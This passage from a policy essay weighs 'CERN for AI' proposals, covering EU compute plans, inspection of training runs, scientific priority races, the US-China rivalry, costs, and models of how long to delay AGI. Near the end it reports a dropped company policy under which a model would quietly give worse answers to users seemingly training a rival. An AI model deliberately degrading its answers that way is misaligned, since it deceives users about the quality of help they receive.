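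Even the public share is uncertain. The Commission is supposed to provide about €5 billion, but it can commit only about €1 billion under its current budget, and the rest depends on a budget that member states are still negotiating. CERN's founders used a treaty to avoid this kind of problem. Hoos and Irgens say the Commission's plans bear little resemblance to CERN and accuse the Commission of changing the meaning of a popular idea. They have an interest in the matter, because CAIRNE has promoted its own version for years, but they are clearly right that the plans differ from CERN on the points that made it independent of industry. The gigafactories would supply companies in the commercial race with more computers, some of which academics could use.

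European leaders want these computers mainly for independence. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned in August 2026 that foreign companies or governments could use a "kill switch" to cut Europe off, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026). The United States had alarmed many European governments in June by restricting foreign access to Claude.

In September 2026, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that work on self-improving AI should slow down and promised to invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could help them slow down. She also announced joint work with Canada and the United Kingdom on testing and verifying advanced models, as Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports. But late in the year she said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and that "we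 need to speed up here", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

The two positions are compatible if the leaders slow down and Europe catches up to a level that is already well understood. They are harder to reconcile if Europe reaches the frontier, because it would then have the same reasons as everyone else to let its own developers go fast. For now the Commission is focusing on AI for particular sectors, such as health, transport and manufacturing. When a journalist asked whether Europe was giving up on general models, von der Leyen said that it had started with the sectors where AI would help most and could widen the effort later, as TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* reports. She expects to review progress in March 2027, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI*.

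CERN has an AI project of its own, which is separate from the proposals for a "CERN for AI". On 15 October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Mistral to build a model called Flare. CNA reports that Flare will use the same idea as a language model but learn from particle collisions instead of text. CERN now uses a chain of specialised programs to turn the raw signals from its detectors into a picture of each collision. Flare would learn the whole process from billions of simulated collisions. According to iXBT's *CERN и Mistral построят фундаментальную модель физики на данных Большого адронного коллайдера* (2026), CERN also hopes Flare will flag unusual signals and help to judge designs for future detectors. The partners have not announced a budget or timetable.

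Flare is a tool for physicists, much as AlphaFold is a tool for biologists, and has little to do with replacing frontier companies. On its website, CERN says it is mainly interested in AI for particular tasks rather than general AI. The agreement also brings a commercial developer, Mistral, into CERN's work. Mistral gains access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets while it competes with American and Chinese companies, and on the day of the announcement its chief executive described frontier models as indispensable to science. If Flare works and both partners share it as they have promised, it will support part of Hassabis's argument, that specialised systems can benefit science before AGI exists. It would not show that a public body could build AGI, or that companies would stop trying.

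### Would inspectors achieve more than a laboratory?

Some critics think the main thing missing is a way to enforce limits on AI developers, and that a CERN for AI would distract from the more urgent task of creating one. They argue that more research will not provide enforcement, and that governments are most likely to fund a new laboratory that trails the leading companies and restrains no one. Merging those companies, combined with a pause, might make AI much safer, but neither the companies nor their governments seem ready for it. The critics would prefer that countries first agree on what no developer may do and then create an agency to check, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites.

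Inspectors could monitor frontier training because it needs huge data centres full of chips. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's secrets stay safe. Inspectors could also visit a site to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. These checks would be better at revealing large undeclared training runs than at revealing what a company did with its declared computers, such as using its own models to design the next one.

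Supporters of a joint laboratory reply that the world could have both a laboratory and a regulator. In the scheme described by the Future of Life Institute (2024), an international agency would let countries build up large amounts of compute only if they accepted verifiable safety rules. A CERN for AI would carry out all frontier training in one facility and share its models with the world under the agency's supervision. Another reply is that inspectors need to know what to look for. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Kevin Frazier argues that international research on AI's risks should take priority over regulation. Nobody can measure how dangerous an AI model is as reliably as an inspector can measure a stock of uranium.

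For anyone who wants a slower race, the critics' objection to the European plans is convincing. It is less convincing against a joint builder of frontier models, but even there it implies that some form of inspection has to come first, as it does in Belfield's plan, because a merged project can safely go slowly only if it knows that nobody is secretly overtaking it. Once inspectors could enforce a speed limit, companies could obey it and stay in business, and governments would no longer need to merge them to slow them down. The remaining reason to merge them would be to put the best safety researchers on one team and stop rewarding them for finishing before someone else.

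## Do researchers and governments race when there is no profit to win?

Scientists raced each other long before they had anything to sell. They earn credit for a discovery mainly by publishing it first, and credit brings them grants, promotions and prizes. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled over who had invented calculus, and in the 1980s two national governments had to settle an argument about who had discovered HIV. In a 1974 survey, nearly two thirds of scientists said someone had beaten them to a result at least once. If these priority races make scientists hurry and cut corners, moving AI from companies to universities won't be enough to make its development slow and careful.

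### Haste in protein science

The best evidence on races to publish first comes from structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins by experiment. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which was later used to train AlphaFold. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses 20,434 structures from this archive to test whether competition lowers the quality of important work. Spending longer on a project improves the work but raises the risk that another team will publish first. Important projects attract more teams, so the paper predicts that scientists will rush them most and do them worst.

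Hill and Stein identified competitive projects by looking for cases where a second team had already deposited a structure of the same or nearly the same protein when the first team's structure came out. They estimated how important each protein would have looked in advance by predicting its later citations from facts scientists already knew, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured quality with standard scores for how well a structure fits the experimental data, including resolution, which researchers cannot manipulate.

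Hill and Stein's results matched the prediction. Proteins at the 90th percentile of importance were about 60% more likely to be in a priority race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished work on the more important proteins about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Difficulty seems to explain little of why work on important proteins was worse. When Hill and Stein allowed for size and complexity, the gap in quality shrank by only about a tenth. A 2024 draft of their study also found that human proteins, which attract more competition, had lower-quality structures even though they were slightly less complex than others on average. The same researcher also did worse work on the more important of her own projects, so the gap was not just due to careless scientists choosing important topics.

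The most useful comparison for AI is with structural genomics groups, whose scientists have federal funding to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and make future discoveries easier. They care less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. As Hill and Stein expected, the quality of these groups' work fell less steeply as a protein's importance rose. A general difference in equipment or skill would not explain this, because it would affect important and unimportant proteins alike. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with researchers from several sciences, varying how competitive they believed a project to be. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

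This suggests that academics are not patient by nature. University and industrial scientists both deposit structures in the archive, and both have reason to publish first. But the structural genomics groups show that scientists behave differently when their funders want something other than publishing first. The effect on speed was also modest. An 11% time saving is very small compared with the ten or twenty years by which Hassabis thinks a non-commercial route would have delayed AGI, although the study compares stronger competition with weaker and cannot show how fast scientists would work with none.

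Rushed structures did little lasting damage, because later teams usually improved them. But improving a structure nearly always required a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on these improvements since 1971. Doing the work carefully the first time would have been cheaper. An AI developer that rushes a chatbot can also pay to repair it later, but one that loses control of a far more capable system may not get the chance.

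Scientists who lose a race also do fairly well. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although the winners received more attention. Suppose another month of work would make a paper 3% more valuable but add a 5% chance that a rival publishes first. If the loser gets nothing, the expected loss from waiting is about 5% of the reward, which exceeds the gain, so the scientist should publish now. If the loser still gets 70% of the credit, the expected loss is only 1.5%, so she should wait. Universities might therefore race less intensely than companies because they divide the rewards more evenly. They would lose this advantage if the first team to build AGI received nearly all the fame.

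### The race to read the human genome

The Human Genome Project is the closest historical case of a public project and a company pursuing the same goal. It began in 1990 as an international effort, paid for mainly by the American government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Its leaders planned to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that he and a maker of scientific instruments were founding a company, later called Celera, to do most of the job in three years. He expected the work to cost about $300 million, a tenth of the public project's planned budget.

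The public scientists had no product to protect, but they still sped up. Within days the Wellcome Trust greatly increased its funding. In September 1998 the project's American leaders moved the finishing date up to 2003 and added the goal of a rough draft by the end of 2001. Six months later they moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. That June, Celera and the public project announced their drafts together at the White House.

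The race changed the order of the work as well as its speed. The public laboratories had been finishing each stretch of DNA to a high standard before moving on. After Celera arrived, they sequenced most of the genome roughly first and left the gaps and errors for later. They completed the accurate version in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan. Competition from Celera was not the only reason for the faster pace. Much faster sequencing machines had come onto the market around the time Celera arrived, and its parent company sold them to both sides.

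Celera restricted access only to the genes it had read before the public project did. It charged substantial fees for access to these genes, and companies that wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. The public project posted its new data within a day on the internet, where anyone could use it, including Celera. Celera's restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had read it too, so none remained by the end of 2003.

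In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had temporarily owned with genes it had not. She estimates that Celera's ownership reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, and that the genes it had held did not catch up after they became free. Williams and Bhaven Sampat later studied patents on human genes and found no such effect on average, perhaps because patent holders have to publish what they protect. Restricting access to the data may therefore have done more harm than owning the rights to it.

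The events of 1998 suggest that a public AI project may abandon a careful timetable when a company threatens to finish first. Its leaders have budgets to defend, and legislators will ask why they should keep funding something a company promises sooner. Williams's result is also a problem for people who want AI to slow down. Open genome data benefited its users by letting more people do more research. If a public AI project published its methods as freely, it might speed up everyone who built on them.

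Other parts of the comparison don't apply to AI. The genome had a fixed length, so both sides knew what finishing meant and could check each other's work. A rough draft was useful and harmed nobody. The public genome project started eight years before its rival and had comparable laboratories. A public AI project would begin far behind companies with many times its computing power, and those companies might not notice it, let alone race against it.

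### The bomb and the Moon

Governments can move very fast without a market when they fear another government. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The project spent about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people, and tested a bomb in July 1945, about three years after the army took charge. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and work continued even after Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

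The Moon race was mostly about prestige. President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, and American astronauts landed in 1969. At the peak of the effort, the space agency NASA received more than 4% of all federal spending. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground. NASA flew no crew for the next twenty months while its engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and it still reached the Moon first. A public project can therefore halt for safety in the middle of a race, although NASA did so only after three astronauts had died.

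Both programmes weaken the claim that AI would slow down without commerce. Commerce seems to matter to AI mainly as a source of money, and governments funded both programmes themselves. They did so for a few years and for a single, definite goal. Congress soon lost interest in paying for more after the Moon landing, and the last astronauts left the Moon in 1972. The White House's AI plan compares the contest with China to the space race. Arbel and Tokson reply that the space race had a finish line, a flag on the Moon, and that they see none in AI. If they are right, a government that entered an AI race could not count on finishing it and moving on.

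### Would a national AI project calm the rivalry with China?

In 2024 an official American commission on relations with China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Supporters of the idea think that China will race whatever the United States does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, wrote that year that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". He argued that a clear American lead would be safer because the United States could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, goes further, saying in a passage quoted by Arbel and Tokson that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does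 not fully share its makers' aims.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control, the usual alternative to racing, is poorly suited to AGI. It proposes other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable. Part of the case is that AGI might judge a crisis more calmly than people do, so fewer wars would begin by mistake.

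Rendall and colleagues think a race would make such mistakes more likely. Governments cannot count AI systems the way they count missiles, so two of them may disagree about who is stronger, and both may expect to win a war. If one feared that its rival's AI would soon find its own submarines or shoot down its missiles, it might strike first in a crisis. It might do so even if James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, is right that simple countermeasures could defeat such a system. A race would also push governments to hand military decisions to machines they did not yet understand, and to spend less time making sure they could control the most capable systems.

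Much of this dispute depends on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues believe China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which one country builds up its strength for defence, the other sees a threat and does the same, and both end up less safe. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A national project would probably send a stronger signal than a company does, because a company can plausibly say it only wants customers. But this may not reassure Chinese planners, because American officials already describe the companies' work as a contest for dominance.

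States may also have more to lose than companies. A company that comes second can still make money, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the second militarily, politically and economically. A government that believes this has a reason to remove any safeguard that slows it down. As a rough estimate from Gan's model, if coming second were worth nothing, the hurdle for two equal competitors would rise from 5.0% a month to 8.0%, almost as high as for three competing companies. In that case, merging the American companies into one national project would do very little to slow the race.

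*Agreements Have a Clock* contains arguments for both sides. In its illustrative example, a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from what the leader has discovered, so a faster leader also speeds up its rival. But a national project might keep its secrets better than companies do. That would be a real advantage, because the paper finds that a follower who learns less from the leader takes longer to catch up.

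According to the same paper, some rules that make the leader's own work safer increase the danger to the world if the follower keeps racing. A monthly limit on risk, for example, delays the leader mostly near the end of the race, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up while both have very capable AI. By that logic, replacing the American companies with a cautious public laboratory could leave the world less safe if China continued at full speed. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period avoid much of this problem.

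Both countries would gain from a pause, but each would be tempted to carry on in secret. In the paper's example, a follower initially needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because both sides' computing power keeps growing. The two governments can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating as long as this catch-up time stays above 6.9 months, which it does for nearly 19 months. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but no agreement would be possible if it cost twice as much.

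A national project could make monitoring easier or harder. Inspectors might find one large government site easier to watch than several companies with data centres around the world. But governments usually keep weapons programmes secret, and the openness that inspection requires can expose a country to attack. The paper leaves out this risk because it counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. A civilian project that expected inspectors from the start would have a much better chance of calming the rivalry than a classified one. An allied project would face the same choice on a larger scale, and would look more threatening to Beijing because it would unite more countries against China.

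### When a public project makes companies more careful

A government could found a careful laboratory in the hope of improving the behaviour of domestic companies rather than winning a race against other states. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and find that "cautious public entry" can leave society better off in some environments. UChicago Harris explains that such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to take more care.

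It may seem odd that another competitor could calm a race. The earlier example of a crowded race helps to explain it. With a 25% chance of a disaster that cost every firm 100, the winner expected to lose 10 and the others 25, so winning was 15 better. Now add a public project so careful that its own AGI would carry only a 5% chance of disaster. A firm that lost to this project would expect to lose just 5. How much that matters depends on how often the project would win the races that the firm does not:

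| Chance that the public project wins if the firm doesn't | Firm's expected result if it doesn't win | Advantage of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −25 | 15 |
| 10% | −23 | 13 |
| 50% | −15 | 5 |
| 75% | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −5 | −5 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism and don't reproduce the conditions in the published model. They suggest that a public project has to be competitive as well as careful. A project with a one-in-ten chance of beating the other firms hardly changes a company's reasons to race. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country advancing a similar model, but Switzerland's Apertus is so far behind the frontier that it belongs near the top of the table, where the public project has little chance of winning.

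The benefit also depends on how dangerous the race already is. In the version with only a few firms, the chance of disaster was 10%, and a winner could expect to gain 8. A firm would lose 10 if another company won and 5 if the public project won. Even if the project was certain to beat every other firm, winning would still be 13 better than losing to the project. A careful public project therefore has the most influence over companies that would prefer that nobody built AGI but are unwilling to let another company build it. Companies that expect to do well from the race have less reason to step aside.

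The project's effect also depends on where it gets its chips and staff. Taking them from the companies would be similar to cutting the companies' income. AGI would probably arrive later, but in a race between a few firms it may also be less safe. A government could avoid that problem by buying new chips for the project, but this would add to the total effort going into AGI.

The project's effect would reverse if ministers judged it on speed. Suppose it accepted the same 25% risk as the companies to keep up with them. A firm that lost to it would again expect to lose 25, so every figure in the last column would return to 15. The publicly funded project would also make the race worse by adding another competitor, as an extra firm does in the model.

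A careful project will face this kind of pressure because work on safety takes resources away from speed. To beat the companies often enough to influence them, it would need either far more resources than they have or a law that held them back. Otherwise it would fall behind, and critics would call it a waste of money. The companies would also have to believe that it would stay careful after an election or a Chinese breakthrough. Its funders could help by rewarding reliable methods and thorough tests, much as the funders of structural genomics reward variety over being first. But they would have to keep to those goals when a company promised to finish first, which the leaders of the Human Genome Project did not do in 1998.

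## What would public development cost, and what would be given up?

Companies would take a careful public project seriously only if it spent money on something like their scale. The most detailed estimate is in a 2024 European report, *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' first on the idea. It puts the cost at €31.5 billion over three years. That includes €13 billion for chips, €5 billion for the equipment connecting them, €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power supply, and €4.5 billion for a staff of 3,000. Energy and other running costs make up the rest.

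The table converts this to a yearly amount and compares it with figures from earlier sections. The figures mix euros and dollars and come from different years, but the gaps between them are far too wide for that to matter.

| Spending | Per year |
|---|---|
| New AI equipment for the EU's shared supercomputers (2024 plan) | €0.27 billion |
| American agencies' funding of academic AI research (2021) | $1.5 billion |
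| The proposed European project | €10.5 billion |
| An American commission's proposal for all non-military AI | $32 billion |
| OpenAI's total costs (2025) | $34 billion |
| Planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta (2026) | $725 billion |

The European project would therefore cost about 40 times as much each year as the EU planned in 2024 to spend on AI equipment for its supercomputers, but less than a third of what OpenAI spent in 2025. The comparison with CERN is also misleading about cost, because the €860 million that private donors have pledged towards CERN's next collider would fund the AI project for about a month.

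The estimate is also out of date. It was for a project that would match the leading companies by 2026 with about 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. Even if each of those did the work of two or three H100s, the project would have about half as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A fixed budget might get the project near the frontier, but it would not keep it there, because keeping up would cost more every year. If the project's costs rose as fast as the cost of the largest training runs, by a factor of 2.4 a year, a budget of €10.5 billion would have to grow to €25 billion in the second year and €60 billion in the third.

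### Who pays when the sales stop

Even the European project would depend partly on commerce, since Petropoulos and colleagues count on private partners and some income from sales. A project with nothing to sell would need taxpayers to cover its full cost.

According to its accounts, Anthropic's operating costs were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, and revenue from customers covered 96% of them. A government that took over a company of that size and stopped selling its models would need about $34 billion a year to run it, slightly more than the American commission wanted for all non-military AI. It would also pass the company's risks to taxpayers, who, unlike investors, did not choose to take them. A finance minister would have to defend the spending every year, when the money could go to hospitals and schools instead.

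Public budgets rarely grow 2.4-fold a year, so a public monopoly would probably have to settle for smaller training runs than the companies plan. People who want AI to slow down may see this as an advantage. A limited budget would be the most dependable way for public ownership to slow research, because it doesn't rely on the staff being patient. But a tight budget also leaves less for safety research unless the funders protect it, and it doesn't slow private developers if they are still free to compete.

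### Are public projects slow and wasteful?

Sceptics often point to ITER, the international fusion reactor that is years behind schedule, and to the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator that Congress cancelled before it was finished. Both were designed as one-of-a-kind machines. An AI laboratory would face less engineering risk because it would mostly buy the kinds of chips and buildings that companies already use. Governments would also lose less if they changed their minds. *CERN for AI* points out that the laboratory could rent its chips to companies and academics, whereas an unfinished accelerator has no such use. The chips' rental value would fall quickly, though, as newer ones came out.

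Delay would harm an AI laboratory more than a physics project. A collider that opens five years late can still find the same particles. The European Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025 and expects the first to open in mid-2028. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow more than 200-fold between those dates.

Governments also like to spread spending across their territory. According to *CERN for AI*, the EU had invested substantial public money in general-purpose AI by 2024, but had scattered it. One programme had less than €100 million to divide among 16 countries, each wanting models in its own language, although larger multilingual models generally do better. Splitting a large training run across distant sites also reduces efficiency, because the chips must exchange data at high speed. *CERN for AI* therefore recommends no more than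 five campuses, which would leave most member countries paying for a data centre somewhere else. That is hard to justify to a parliament, and I think the pressure to spread spending is a likelier source of waste than the engineering.

Other public projects, such as the Human Genome Project and the first Moon landing, finished on time or early. Much of the return on public research also goes to people who never paid for it, as DeepMind's use of the public protein archive shows. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski traces cloud computing and the modern software industry to the open protocols of the early internet, which began as a research network. We can't infer the average return on public projects from these successes, because people forget the failures. But the successes do show why licence income would be a poor measure of a public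 laboratory's worth.

Whether slowness is a drawback for such a laboratory depends on what people want from it. The European planners would consider it a failure if it arrived three years late, while Hassabis was attracted by the extra decade. But even he would gain little from the usual delays of public projects. Extra time is useful only if somebody spends it making AI safer, and a laboratory that argues for two years over where to build its data centre does no safety research there in the meantime.

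### What a delay costs in lives

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that these deaths make it harmful to delay superintelligent AI. He expects that such an AI, if it shared human aims, would speed up medicine enormously and perhaps reverse ageing. On that view, building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness than like Russian roulette.

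About 62 million people die each year, nearly 0.8% of the world's eight billion. Delaying AGI by ten years would result in up to 620 million additional deaths if AGI would have saved everyone who died in that time. This is an upper limit, since nobody knows whether AGI could cure ageing, and new treatments take years to test and distribute.

The deaths during a delay can be compared with the risk it removes. In Gan's illustrative scenario, racing labs complete the last stage of development in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule extends it to 69 months and removes most of the danger. About 264 million people, or 3.3% of those alive, would die during the extra 51 months. Suppose that the delay cuts the risk to about 5%, that a catastrophe kills everyone and that a safe AGI ends death from disease at once. Then 25% of people can expect to reach a safe AGI if the labs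 race, compared with 92% under the common rule (95% of the 96.7% who survive the wait).

The other rows use the same 51 months with invented risks:

| Catastrophe risk at full speed | Risk after the delay | People who reach safe AGI at full speed | People who reach it after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 25% | 92% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% | 92% |
| 10% | 5% | 90% | 92% |
| 5% | 3% | 95% | 94% |

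On this count, a delay of 51 months is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a little more than three percentage points. A ten-year delay has to lower it by about eight points and a twenty-year delay by about sixteen. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, median estimates of the risk range from 5% to 10%. At 5%, a ten-year delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it made AI perfectly safe. At 10%, it would have to remove about three quarters of the risk. So people who accept those survey figures can't justify Hassabis's lost decade by its benefit to people now alive. They would need another reason, such as the interests of future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out.

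Waiting for AGI would do less harm under Hassabis's own plan, because specialised systems like AlphaFold would go on producing treatments. Bostrom accepts this logic. If people became confident that medicine, without AGI, would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with no more risk of dying first than they now face in waiting ten. A general system would also have less to add if specialised AI can achieve that much, which further weakens the case for hurrying towards it.

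The economic loss depends on whether a policy delays the use of existing AI or the development of better models. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that existing AI systems can already raise productivity by 25% on average. A ban on selling AI would put that gain at risk immediately, while a limit on research would postpone only the further gains from better models.

### How much risk are the benefits worth?

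In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what chance of human extinction society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. Ten years of growth at the higher rate would make people about 2.7 times as rich as today, compared with 1.2 times at the lower rate. How much they would benefit depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

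In one of his cases, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's and being dead is worth 0. A year at today's standard of living is therefore worth 6, which fits American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to someone who consumes $40,000. Unlimited consumption would raise that to 7, so AI could make a year at most a sixth better than it is today.

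Jones adds up the value of all future years, counting each at 2% less than the one before to allow for impatience and ordinary deaths. The total is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g), where g is the growth rate. Without AI, growth is 2% and the total is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI, if growth rises to 10%, the total is 350 − 8.3, or about 341.7. Extinction counts as 0, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of survival is at least 325/341.7, or about 95.1%, which means the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%.

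Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than extra money does, because someone who is already well off gains little from more consumption but a great deal from more years to enjoy it. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the total becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
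|---|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion of about 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (3) | 1.9% | 27% |

These are the highest risks worth taking if the alternative is never to use the technology, so they don't justify rushing. A patient who would accept a 29% risk of dying in an operation would still wait a year for a surgeon who could do it with a 5% risk. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until safety research has reduced the danger as far as it can, but he doesn't model the delay.

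Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) do model waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, and reach a more cautious answer. In their model, each industry chooses when to switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and an industry that has already switched may be unable to go back. These disasters need not be deadly, and include mass unemployment, disinformation that damages democracy, and cyberattacks.

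In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the longer a technology is used without a disaster, the less likely it is to be dangerous. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after twenty to about 3%. The model therefore implies that society should first adopt the technology in a few industries where it could do the least harm, and speed up later. Under some conditions, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Firms in the model tend to adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm.

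The result depends on assuming that some harm is permanent and that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses the technology. The second assumption favors the case for less commercial deployment. If most of the learning came from use, as Hassabis suggests when he talks about faults that only millions of users find, society would learn less from a slow start. The model also leaves out longer lives, the benefit that most raised the acceptable risk in Jones's calculation.

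Bostrom's argument centres on that benefit. He counts only people alive now and assumes they would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they could stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. If the choice were between launching it immediately and never, launching would raise a person's life expectancy as long as the risk of death was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. That threshold falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life.

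When waiting makes the technology safer, the best time to launch comes from a formula:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best time to launch is after about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best time is after a little over nine years. In both cases the risk has fallen to about 19% by launch. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, which is about the same as a person's chance of dying during the extra year of waiting.

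The wait is this short largely because the formula assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. That rate comes from an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people alive today will die several decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, fewer than one person in 125 dies each year. With that rate in the formula, the best wait from a 20% risk is about eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is about 6%. The true wait would be somewhat shorter than eleven years, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages. But even someone who cares only about people now alive, and expects them to live for centuries, could reasonably prefer a delay like the one Hassabis wanted.

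Bostrom's more elaborate versions allow for impatience, better quality of life and faster safety research once there is a finished system to study. In many of them it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hassabis wanted to spend the extra time before AGI, understanding each step on the way. They disagree partly about when safety researchers learn most. If researchers learn most from the finished system, slowing the early stages wastes time, but a developer must then be able to pause just when its rivals have most to gain by continuing.

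The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65. Bostrom's argument implies that older people should generally want AGI sooner than younger people do, because they have less time to wait. Haggstrom's view is consistent with that argument because he also thinks the risk is high, but it shows how much more the estimate of risk can matter than age. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told critics that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people, but that he thought this view worth studying as one part of a fuller one.

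Counting future generations can raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting for AI's benefits. In Jones's model, if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the distant future counts for more, because extinction would destroy all of it. If AI also lengthens lives, every later generation gains too, and the acceptable risk can exceed 90%. This result is better evidence of a weakness in the method than of how much AI risk to accept, because few people would accept a 90% chance of extinction for the chance that later generations could live to 200.

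### One laboratory with all the power

A single public project would put control of a very powerful technology in one place. Konwinski criticizes today's companies for concentrated control, saying they have created a "permissioned frontier" where a few people decide who may do research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

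He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computers paid for by governments, charities and companies. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest private laboratories. The commons would let more people take part in research but leave the companies in the lead, so it would address concerns about power better than concerns about speed.

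Supporters of a single project reply that power over AI is already concentrated, and that a body answerable to many governments would be better than a few chief executives. Brundage's plan to spread important decisions among many governments is a serious attempt at this. But companies can at least check one another, because customers and staff can leave one that abuses its position. They couldn't do that if the only developer were a lawful monopoly. I find this the strongest objection to a merged project, though it applies much less to inspectors who enforce a speed limit on several developers.

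Military control is a related danger. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work from civilian to military laboratories, with less openness, less democratic oversight and a greater risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. A founding treaty could forbid military work, as CERN's does. That has worked for particle physics, which has had little military use since CERN was founded. A host country would have a much stronger reason to break the treaty if it believed AGI would decide a war, and the computers would be on its territory.

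A single authority might also never decide that AI was safe enough, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Those in charge are likely to be neither very old nor very sick, so they may prefer to leave the decision to their successors. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this among several developers, but not necessarily under one international body. The body's founders could require it to publish its evidence and vote again by set dates, though deadlines would bring back some of the pressure that the project was meant to remove.

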